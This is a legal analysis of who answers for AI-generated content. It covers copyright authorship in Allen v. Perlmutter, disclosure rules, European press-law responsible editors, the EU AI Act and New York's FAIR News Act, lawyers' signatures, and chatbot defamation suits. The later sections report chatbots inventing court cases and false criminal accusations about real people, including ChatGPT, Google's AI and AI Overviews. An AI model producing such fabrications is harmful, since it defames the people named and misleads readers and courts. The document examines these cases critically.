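In August 2025 Allen asked the federal court in Colorado to rule in his favor. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he compared his use of AI to the use of a camera, a comparison that goes back to *Burrow-Giles* and Sarony's portrait of Wilde. Allen argued that an author need not physically make a work, and he cited research suggesting that Sarony had relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. He added that photographers can have copyright in pictures that depend a good deal on luck. In his view, the image reflected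 his conception, and the Office had invented a new standard from a remark its head made in 1965.

The government's lawyers replied in January 2026. They agreed that using a machine changes nothing and that authors may delegate physical work. But they argued that Sarony had chosen the pose, costume and lighting that appeared in his picture. Allen had not claimed to specify how many people would be in his picture, what they would wear, what the background would be or where the light would come from. The lawyers compared him to a collector who gives an artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

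The lawyers also cited Midjourney's instructions to users, which recommended short, simple prompts and warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In one example, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced 12 green pitchers with different shapes and eyes. The lawyers used Allen's 624 attempts against him, arguing that he had to keep trying because he could not determine what the system would produce.

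The evidence about Midjourney is strong, but the argument about the 624 attempts is only partly convincing. The lawyers wrote that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. That may be true of the software, but Allen could have learned from each result how to write the next prompt. The variations feature also let him steer a little by producing pictures similar to the one he had chosen. A more serious problem for him is that, without the prompts, nobody can check how closely the picture followed them.

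As a fallback, Allen argued that he could adopt what Midjourney had produced. He relied on *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The judges remarked that a copyist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result and copyright it. The government's lawyers answered that the remark was not part of the holding, and that the slip would in any case be the copyist's own. Allen wanted to adopt expression that he had not made even by accident. He had conceded that picking a shell off a beach may not make someone its owner.

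The government has the better argument on this point. If approving a finished picture were enough for authorship, a collector could become the author of a commissioned painting by approving it. The camera comparison is harder to dismiss, because a casual photographer may also make very few choices. The lawyers respond that copyright in a photograph covers only what the photographer contributed, such as the angle or the lighting. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover his subjects' pose, their clothing or the church behind them. Allen could have had a limited copyright of that kind, and the Office says it probably would have registered his edits.

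The case was still pending in May 2026, and there were no reports of a ruling by early December. Even a win for Allen might settle little. The court must interpret the Copyright Act for itself, but the government argues that it should defer to the Office's findings about what Midjourney users could control. Its lawyers add that the court could only send the application back for reconsideration, not order the Office to register it. They also exclude from their argument newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English, so a decision about the 2022 version of Midjourney may be of little help to users of those models.

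### Objections to the test

Some legal scholars think the U.S. Copyright Office's test for authorship is too strict. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should be the author if she instructs an AI system in enough detail for the output to reflect her original conception. Another commenter, Christa Laser, wrote that detailed prompts can give users remarkable control over lighting, pose, style and setting. On this view, the test excludes people who have used prompts to do roughly what Sarony did in his studio.

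The objection has some force, because the Office's evidence that most prompts leave most details open does not prove that every prompt does. The Authors Guild, which largely sided with the Office, allowed that a few prompts might be directive enough for authorship. But Samuelson and her colleagues' standard requires the output to match what the user had in mind, and an examiner who sees only the finished picture cannot easily confirm that it does. A user could see a result she had never imagined and sincerely come to believe that she had wanted it all along.

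A Chinese court also accepted that copyright requires a human author but reached a different result. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had made an image with the image generator Stable Diffusion was its author. It found that his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments showed intellectual achievement and personal expression. Japanese guidelines from 2024 list the number of attempts as one of several factors, along with the content of the prompts and the user's choice among the results.

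A legal system can insist on a human author and still treat prompting as authorship. The American position also depends on the judgment that people writing prompts are choosing ideas rather than expression. That judgment is reasonable when someone asks for a Shakespearean poem, but more debatable when someone has specified most of what a viewer will see.

Critics also complain that the test is vague. *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026) observes that decisions before the 2025 report showed a willingness to register works with a certain amount of human input but never stated how much. The report did rule out prompts alone as a basis for authorship, which settles the most common case. But applicants who arrange or modify AI output still have only the general standard of originality and a few examples to guide them.

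Creative control may be the wrong thing to measure in the first place. A 1988 British statute allowed copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author, and treated whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. Authorship under this rule depends on who organized the work's production, not who shaped its expression. A court applying it would probably have identified Allen as the author without examining his prompts. But the rule gives up the link between copyright and human creativity.

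### Disclaimers and false statements

Under the U.S. Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, an applicant for registration must disclose any AI-generated material in the work, unless the amount is trivial. The applicant names the human author, briefly describes what that person contributed, and excludes the AI-generated material from the claim. She should not list the AI system or the company behind it as an author. If she is unsure how to fill in the form, she can simply state that the work contains AI-generated material, and an examiner will contact her.

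The requirement also applies to works made without AI. Someone who registers a new edition of a public-domain novel has to exclude the novel and claim only the new material, such as an introduction. The Copyright Office does not ask applicants to list their tools or calculate how much each one produced. The requirement is meant to make the registration certificate accurate, since courts rely on it.

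The government's lawyers said in January 2026 that the U.S. Copyright Office had granted thousands of registrations for works created using AI. The Office had earlier counted hundreds, but the two counts may not cover the same things, so comparing them is a poor way to measure growth. Both show that a work can be registered even when the applicant discloses using AI.

An applicant who failed to disclose AI-generated material can correct a pending application or, if the work is already registered, file a supplementary registration. If she does neither, the Office may cancel the registration. A court may also disregard it in an infringement suit under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, but only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate, or was willfully blind to that, and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated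 a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created.

Section 506(e) of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly misstate a material fact in an application, with a fine of up to $2,500. An honest mistake about whether a heavily edited paragraph counts as AI-generated would not be a crime under this section. The Office receives about half a million applications a year and depends largely on what applicants tell it, so a false statement may go unnoticed unless the work becomes famous or someone contests the copyright. These duties and penalties apply only to people who seek registration, so someone who publishes AI output without applying does not have to tell the Office how it was made.

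## Rules that make a named person answer for published content

An applicant for copyright registration gives the Copyright Office her name because she wants a certificate, but a named-person rule usually applies whether or not the publisher wants anything from the state. It also differs from a labeling rule, which requires a publisher to disclose that AI produced a text. If the false profile of the local official had been labeled "made with AI", readers might have doubted it, but the official still wouldn't have known whom to ask about the builder. If it had carried a name instead, she would have had someone to write to, but readers would have learned nothing about the chatbot.

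Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, which took effect in 2020, requires publishers of journalistic websites to name a responsible person. The same section requires anyone who posts automated messages on a social network to disclose the automation if the account looks like a human's. Complying with one duty does not excuse a publisher from the other.

### Naming authors in order to punish them

Rules that make a named person answer for published content are older than authors' copyright. In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court that policed the English press, decreed that every printed book must carry the names of its printer and its author. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, and its controls on printing lapsed. In January 1642 the House of Commons told the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, to make sure printers published nothing without the author's name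 and consent. A printer who disobeyed would face proceedings as both printer and author.

The consent requirement gave writers some protection against unauthorized printing. But the penalty suggests that the Commons mainly wanted someone to answer for each pamphlet. If the author's name was missing, the printer had to answer in the author's place, and his press made him easier to find than the writer.

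The Licensing Act of 1662 let authors leave their names off the title page, but a printer had to reveal the author's name if the official who licensed the book asked. The next year, officials caught the London printer John Twyn with sheets of a book that justified rebellion against the king. Twyn did not name the author. A court convicted him of treason, and the authorities executed him in 1664.

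In his 1969 lecture *What Is an Author?*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that texts began to have authors, other than mythical or sacred figures, to the extent that the authorities could punish people for writing them. He said that writing was a risky act before it was property, and that strict ownership rules arrived only around the end of the eighteenth century.

The historian Roger Chartier, in *The Order of Books*, agrees with Foucault that censorship gave the author's name an early legal function. He cites a French royal edict of 1551 that required printed books to carry the author's name, and lists of banned books from the same period that theologians organized by author. But he also finds older reasons for attaching names to texts. In the fourteenth century, Petrarch wanted control over how scribes copied his poems, and some manuscripts gathered one writer's works into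 a single volume. Foucault's dates also need correcting, because English authors gained a statutory right in their books in 1710. Even after that, the book historian James Raven has shown, most novels published in Britain in the later eighteenth century did not name their authors.

Governments used authors' names to find people to punish, but that doesn't explain authorship as a whole. The 1642 order shows, more narrowly, that the Commons was already separating the question of who wrote a text from the question of who should answer for it. The order made a printer answer as the author of a pamphlet even if he hadn't written it.

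### How European press laws choose the person

Modern press laws depend less on finding the writer. In France, Sweden and Germany, a publisher designates someone in advance to answer for what it publishes, and that person may have written none of it.

France's press law of 1881 requires every periodical to have a publication director. If an article contains an offense such as criminal defamation, the director or publisher is liable first, then the author if there is no director or publisher to prosecute, then the printer, and then the people who sell, distribute or post the material. The author can still face charges as an accomplice when the director stands trial. Blaming a chatbot would do little to help a newspaper that printed the false profile, because its director would be the first person liable, regardless of who or what wrote the text.

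French law lets a private individual who runs a website as an amateur keep her name from the public if she gives it to the company that hosts the site. A court can then obtain the name when it needs to.

Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, makes one person answer for what a periodical publishes. The owner appoints a responsible editor, who must have the power to decide what goes in, and nothing may be published against the editor's will. The editor alone is liable for almost any offense in the periodical. The law treats everything in it as published with the editor's knowledge, so not having read an article is no defense. Reporters are not liable. The editor cannot be anonymous, but everyone else who worked on an article can, and the authorities generally may not try to identify anonymous contributors. If the periodical has no qualified editor, liability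 passes to the owner and then to the printer.

Swedish websites outside the traditional media can choose to join this system by applying for a certificate and appointing a responsible editor. In return, they receive the constitutional protection that newspapers have. Like copyright, this protection is conditional, but the condition is accepting responsibility for the content rather than having created it.

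Germany is stricter about who the person can be. The person responsible for a journalistic website must live in Germany and have full legal capacity. A court must not have stripped her of the right to hold public office, and prosecutors must be able to pursue her without restriction, which rules out a member of parliament with immunity. Only a human being, not a company, can meet these conditions. The website must publish her name and address, and if it names several people, it must show which part each answers for. Under many state press laws, a newspaper's responsible editor commits an offense by deliberately or negligently failing to keep criminal content out of the paper.

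Under these rules, the named person may have little actual responsibility for the content. In the German Empire, socialist newspapers employed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", whose main job was to serve the prison sentences while other people ran the paper. Sweden's law addresses this problem by giving the responsible editor authority over the contents. It cannot make an editor use that authority, but it stops an owner from hiring someone to take the blame and then overruling him.

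### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a version of the editor's role to AI output. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorizes to detect or prosecute crime are also exempt. Human review does not remove the duty to disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video.

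Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed several of the Act's other deadlines. The amendments gave extra time under Article 50 only to companies whose generative systems were already on the market, which had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output. They did not postpone the duty to label text.

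A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, accompanies the article (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have since judged the code adequate for showing compliance. Signatories promise to maintain policies for human review and to ensure that someone holds editorial responsibility. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

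The European Commission (2026) set a fairly demanding standard for review in its guidelines of July 20. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which means at least checking its facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, nor is having a second AI system edit the article. The text loses the exemption if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved it. An AI-generated newspaper summary vetted by an editor-in-chief would qualify, but a self-published AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed would not.

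The requirement of editorial responsibility is looser. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it, as long as they have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Under the guidelines, the identity and contact details of the responsible company, person or "function" should be easy to find, for example in a website's terms and conditions. Article 50(4) itself does not mention publishing a name. German law would still require a German news site to name a person, but the AI Act would accept the company and a general email address. The public may therefore never learn who did the human review that the Act requires.

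Suppose a local news company had published the profile of the official. The guidelines count local politics as a matter of public interest, so the company would have had to label the profile or have someone check the story about the builder. If it did neither, it could be fined for the missing label, though not for the falsehood. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small business. An editor who checked the story properly and still got it wrong would keep the exemption, and the official would have to rely on defamation law. A resident who posted the profile on the town forum privately would not have to label it, because the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use.

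Machine-readable marks will not identify anyone either. The European Commission says that marking concerns how the content was made, not "who created the content", and that companies should not process information about the creator for marking.

The guidelines come closer to a named-person rule for AI agents. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that developers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Under such a rule, Shambaugh would have known who was behind MJ Rathbun. But the relevant part of Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The duty to identify the person behind it is the Commission's interpretation, and a court might not read the text that way.

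### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature has passed a bill that uses copyright law to decide which news needs a label. As introduced by Senator Patricia Fahy in July 2025, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) required a human worker with authority to approve, reject or change AI-generated news to review it before publication. That version also restricted the use of journalists' work to train AI and protected newsroom jobs.

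The bill that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June 2026 drops almost all of that. It requires only a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", and does not require anyone to review the content or put a name to it. The attorney general can seek a court order against violations, with penalties of $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each later one. Content that is eligible for copyright registration does not need the label.

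The exemption therefore depends on the control test and covers different cases from the European one. A website could have AI write an article, have an employee rewrite most of the sentences without checking any facts, and publish it in New York without a label, but in the European Union it would need to disclose its use of AI. A reporter who verified every claim in an AI-written article and found nothing to change would need the label in New York but not in the European Union, provided that someone held editorial responsibility.

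Opponents disagree about how much the exemption matters. The New York State Broadcasters Association says in its *NY Legislative Update* that the law may have little practical effect, because nearly everything stations broadcast is eligible for copyright. In *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), the R Street Institute expects newsrooms to struggle with an unsettled question of copyright law for each article and image, and to respond by labeling everything or giving up AI. The broadcasters are probably right about reports with a presenter and filmed footage, but the think tank's worry is more realistic for written articles. An article generated straight from a prompt needs a label, but an editor who has reworked half of one would have to guess how the Copyright Office would treat it. The bill also leaves open whether a human's arrangement of AI-generated items would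 exempt the items themselves.

Another weakness of Fahy's bill is that it would not require websites to say who runs them. Fahy told the Senate that soon after she introduced the bill, an article she described as clearly AI-generated wrongly announced that the bill had passed. The website listed no directors and gave no source, according to Whittaker (2026), in *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*. The bill would have required that website to add a label, but the attorney general would have had to find out who ran it before enforcing anything.

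The bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1. On November 4, it was one of 388 bills still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, according to NYPIRG's *WITH ELECTION IN REAR VIEW MIRROR, GOVERNOR HOCHUL MUST DECIDE THE FATE* (2026). She has until December 31 to sign or veto it, as Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) explains, and it would take effect 60 days after she signed.

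Hochul's veto of another AI bill is not encouraging for supporters of the FAIR News Act. That bill would have made AI platforms warn users that the platforms' output might be inaccurate. Meta's AI had invented sexual harassment allegations about state legislators, including the bill's sponsors. Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, partly because it covered artistic and expressive content and might conflict with free-speech protections, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it regulates the press, which also has strong constitutional protection.

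### Lawyers' signatures and medical authors

Some professions already make a person answer for a text regardless of how it was written. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading and motion by name and give contact details. People without lawyers sign for themselves. A judge must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly signs it.

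Whoever presents the paper also certifies its contents and purpose, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry. Its legal arguments must have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims must have supporting evidence or be likely to have it after further investigation. The paper must not have an improper purpose, such as harassment. A judge can punish violations with a penalty, an order to pay the other side's legal fees or a non-monetary order, but only as far as deterrence requires.

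In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge applied the rule to AI output. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research and wrote a court filing that cited decisions the chatbot had made up. He wasn't admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and told them to write to each real judge whom ChatGPT had credited with a fake opinion. Although LoDuca hadn't written the filing or used the chatbot, he was responsible because he had signed it and made no inquiry of his own.

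A lawyer who signs a court filing under Rule 11 adopts its text. Adopting Midjourney's picture has not made Jason Allen its author, but a judge applying Rule 11 does not need to know who determined the expression. The lawyer must be able to defend the text because they submitted it.

The rule on whether a firm is also responsible has changed. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges could sanction only the individual who signed. Justice Scalia wrote that the purpose was to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible in all but exceptional cases. Clients and opponents thus have a person to question and an organization with more money behind that person. Neither the AI Act nor the FAIR News Act ensures both.

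Medical journals place similar duties on authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to draft or critically revise the article, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Each author should also be able to say which co-authors were responsible for the other parts.

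In 2023 the committee added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for everything they submit. Copyright law also bars machine authors, but Judge Millett based that bar on the Copyright Act rather than on accountability. The committee's definition of an author also excludes some people whom a rule that required only a named person would accept, such as a head of department who had no part in a study but offers to take the blame for it.

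### Anonymous speech and compelled disclosure in the United States

A general rule that everyone who publishes AI output must sign it would probably violate the First Amendment. Los Angeles once required handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people who wrote, printed and distributed them. The city fined Manuel Talley $10 over handbills that urged a boycott of merchants whose suppliers discriminated in hiring. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. Justice Black wrote that under the English licensing laws, exposing the names of writers and printers had reduced the circulation of writing critical of the government. He added that the *Federalist Papers* were published under a pseudonym. The city said it wanted to trace people responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. Black answered that the ordinance was not limited to those wrongs,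 and he left open whether a narrower one would be valid.

Thirty-five years later the Court protected a leafleter in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had opposed a school tax in leaflets she composed on her home computer, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name. The justices held that an author's decision to stay anonymous is like any other decision about what to include or leave out, so the state needed a very strong reason to override it. They accepted that preventing lies in elections was a legitimate aim, but Ohio already had laws against such lies, and this statute applied even to leaflets that were entirely true. The Court also thought that knowing a private citizen's name would do little to help most readers decide whether to believe her.

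McIntyre would probably have kept that protection if a chatbot had drafted her leaflet. It is less clear whether the protection covers an agent whose output nobody reads before it is published. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to accept that a chatbot's output was speech. But readers have First Amendment interests too, and an agent's operator may have chosen its message, so legislators can't assume that courts will leave agents unprotected.

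A plaintiff can sue an anonymous speaker. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman in Delaware wanted an internet provider to identify someone who had insulted him on a local blog. The state's supreme court held that a public figure must first produce enough evidence to support the parts of his defamation claim that he can prove without knowing who the speaker is. The councilman failed because no reasonable reader would have taken the posts for statements of fact. The official in the false profile would have a stronger case, since the accusation that she took money from a builder is a claim of fact and she could offer evidence against it. She would learn the speaker's name only if the forum or an internet provider had kept records that led to it.

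A related objection to compulsory labels is that the government usually may not dictate what a speaker says. Advertising is the main exception. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told Ethics and Journalism that the FAIR News Act would force news organizations to take a position on a public controversy. That may overstate what a short notice conveys, but his underlying point is sound. A court would probably test a label on editorial content much more strictly than one on an advertisement, and the bill's declared purpose of preserving "human news work" would make it harder to defend as simply a measure against deception.

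Narrower named-person rules have survived. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld a requirement that certain election advertisements identify who was responsible for them. The timing of disclosure also matters. Colorado required people who collected signatures for ballot measures to wear name badges and file a sworn statement with their names and addresses. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down the badges, which exposed collectors while they were trying to persuade people, and contrasted them with the sworn statement, which the state received afterwards. A confidential register of the people who operate AI agents would therefore have a better chance of surviving than a rule requiring a name on every post. But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court rejected a California rule under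 which the state collected the names of charities' major donors in bulk but seldom used them. A register of every chatbot user would have the same defect.

The most useful precedent for a conditional benefit is a 1912 act of Congress that required newspapers and magazines using cheap second-class mail to file and publish the names of their editors, publishers and owners. Publishers challenged the law as an attack on press freedom, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913) as a condition of the postal discount. American periodicals that mail at the reduced rate still print a yearly statement naming their publisher and editors. Judges today are more skeptical of benefits that the government offers in exchange for constitutional rights, so the case may not support a condition that regulates more of what an article says.

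Congress could therefore offer publishers a benefit for naming a person who answers for their AI output. The exemption from labeling in Article 50(4) would be hard to copy, because an exemption has value only if the government can require the label. It is doubtful that the US government can do so for news, so Congress would have to offer something else, such as a subsidy or a lower postal rate.

Court filings face fewer of these obstacles. A lawyer who signs a motion is asking a judge to use the power of the state against someone, and the judge and the other side need to know who vouches for the request. The lawyer also holds a license that makes her an officer of the court, and she can still publish anonymously outside court. Even when a judge allows a plaintiff to sue under a pseudonym, the plaintiff's lawyer signs the complaint in her own name. But states cannot regulate everything professionals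 say. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. Medical journals are private publishers, so they are free to reject unsigned articles. A state that ordered them to do so would be regulating the press, and would have to defend the order against *Talley* and *McIntyre*.

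## Who is liable when AI output does harm

A judge can tell from a lawyer's signature whom to punish, but most AI output is unsigned. A person it harms can still sue, possibly someone whose name never appeared on the text. The official in the false profile might sue the resident who posted it, the company that developed the chatbot or the owner of the forum. Her chances depend on rules about excuses, defective products, defamation and online publishing, not on who, if anyone, owns the copyright.

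### Laws against blaming the machine

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil suit that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature passed the measure as AB 316, with a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

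The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316 sets out a general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". AB 316 supplements that rule and does not create a new claim. A plaintiff who relies on the rule still has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

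These remaining defenses limit what the law can do about Matthias's responsibility gap. AB 316 would stop the manufacturer of his adaptive elevator from using the elevator's independence as a defense. But the manufacturer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which was always the stronger argument. The law firm Baker Botts fairly describes the ban as narrow, but it is the closest thing in liability law to copyright's bar on machine authors.

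Bills in Ohio and Missouri would go further. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them legal personhood. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), an AI system could not marry, own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability. The bill would make users liable for harm and require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritize safety in design. A House committee held hearings in October and November 2025, but the bill was still in that committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

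Missouri legislators introduced several versions of an AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act. Senate Bill 859 would have made developers and owners answer for "any direct or indirect harm" from their systems, according to LegiPlex's *Missouri Senate Bill SB859*. Courts could also have "pierced the corporate veil" in some cases, making a parent company pay for what its subsidiary did. Another version, in LegiList's *SB 1474*, assigned any assets associated with an AI system to people or organizations.

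A Senate committee put the Act into a broader bill, SB 1012, which reached a House committee in May 2026. The technology trade group NetChoice opposed it there, arguing in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (Bos, 2026) that the bill would create an "untenable regulatory and liability regime". None of the versions became law. According to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a survey of state AI law, the only AI measure to pass that session was a ban on advertising AI as able to provide therapy.

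The declaration that AI is not sentient adds little to these bills, since corporations aren't sentient either and can still be sued. The denial of personhood matters more, because a legal person can own money and lose it in a lawsuit. Delaware may be moving the other way. In July 2026 its officials announced a plan for a new legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026). If such a firm published the false profile, the official could presumably sue it and collect damages from its assets, but there might be nobody who could explain to her where the story came from.

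### Negligence, product liability and the AI LEAD Act

To win a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her harm. Strict product liability depends instead on whether the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the company sold it. A developer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly for false accusations would have a good defense to a negligence claim, but the same tests would not defeat a strict liability claim if the chatbot was defective anyway.

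American courts have been reluctant to apply strict liability to information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product liability claims for defects in a chatbot app, but not for the ideas or expression in it. The official would have trouble with that distinction, because the wording of the profile harmed her.

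The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would settle part of this question by classifying AI systems as products. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant could establish a developer's liability by proving that the developer failed to use reasonable care in the design, gave inadequate instructions or warnings, broke an express warranty, or sold a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill therefore combines negligence with strict liability, so a claimant who couldn't prove carelessness might still win by proving the defect.

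Businesses that deploy someone else's AI system would face less liability. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, they would be liable if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A newspaper that used a chatbot as supplied would usually not be liable under that rule, though it could still be sued for defamation over what it published.

Under the bill, individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the bill would cover harm that occurred before its enactment, which raises concerns about fairness and due process. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. It had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless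 it passes first.

Under a law like this, the defendant would usually be a company, and the claimant would not have to identify anyone who worked there. That would make it easier to get compensation for harm caused by a system that hundreds of engineers built. It would also let the company pay a judgment without any particular employee having to account for the design.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The official's most obvious claim is defamation. She would have to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about her to at least one other person, and was at fault. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence, but public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The official would have to meet this harder standard because an accusation of taking a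 builder's money for a permit concerns her public duties.

The first American ruling on defamation by a chatbot went against the plaintiff. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation, but the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025, before any trial.

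Walters lost on more than one ground. Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output for fact (Covington, 2025). The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Walters failed to show that the journalist believed the summary (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination*, 2025). Cason also found neither negligence nor actual malice. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2025) concludes from her reasoning that a developer isn't automatically liable for false statements its model generates, and that its efforts to reduce errors may be enough to disprove malice.

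The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. One skeptical journalist, who could check the false summary, read it. Readers of a town forum would have no reason to doubt the profile, and they might never see the chatbot's warning, because the resident could have left it out when he copied the text.

### The suits against Google and Meta

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is based on a longer history of complaints. He lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol and that he shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that they are true. It argued that he had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages, but on July 24 Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

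Part of Starbuck's evidence is output from Google's AI. He says it generated a message saying it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about him, and another saying it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he was relying on the output of a system he called unreliable. Adams let the allegations stand because a Delaware plaintiff needs only a possible claim at this stage. The messages are still poor evidence, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal record could also have invented them.

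Starbuck's letters to Google are more promising. Its legal department received them on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its system sometimes made things up, and he had no evidence that anyone there knew the particular output at issue would probably be false. If Starbuck's letters identified the falsehoods, somebody at Google may have known about them and done nothing. The letters were not in the court record, so Adams could say only that this was possible.

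The malice must belong to a human, even when the defendant is a company. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, points out that the relevant knowledge is Google's, not the AI's. The plaintiff must then trace that knowledge to the people at the company who were responsible for the publication. This is simple with a newspaper, where an editor approved the article, but no one at Google read the 22 statements before users did. Adams noted that there is little case law on the problem and declined to rule out that the legal department was responsible, since managing an AI system is "a team effort".

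Liability for defaming a public figure can therefore depend on finding a human who knew the statement was false, even though the company pays. A complaint can inform that person, so victims have a reason to write to the company early. But the system may produce a different falsehood the next day, and nobody at the company would learn from a letter about a riot that the next answer will mention a shooting.

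James Keene's case against Google raises the same issue. Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit proceed. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google had argued that ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact because of its disclaimers. The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

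Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that he complained three times in 2025, that Google privately apologized and blamed an unknown error, and that new false statements appeared as late as September 28, 2026. He also has to prove actual malice. If his account is accurate, Google can hardly claim it didn't know about the problem, but it could still argue that it tried to fix it.

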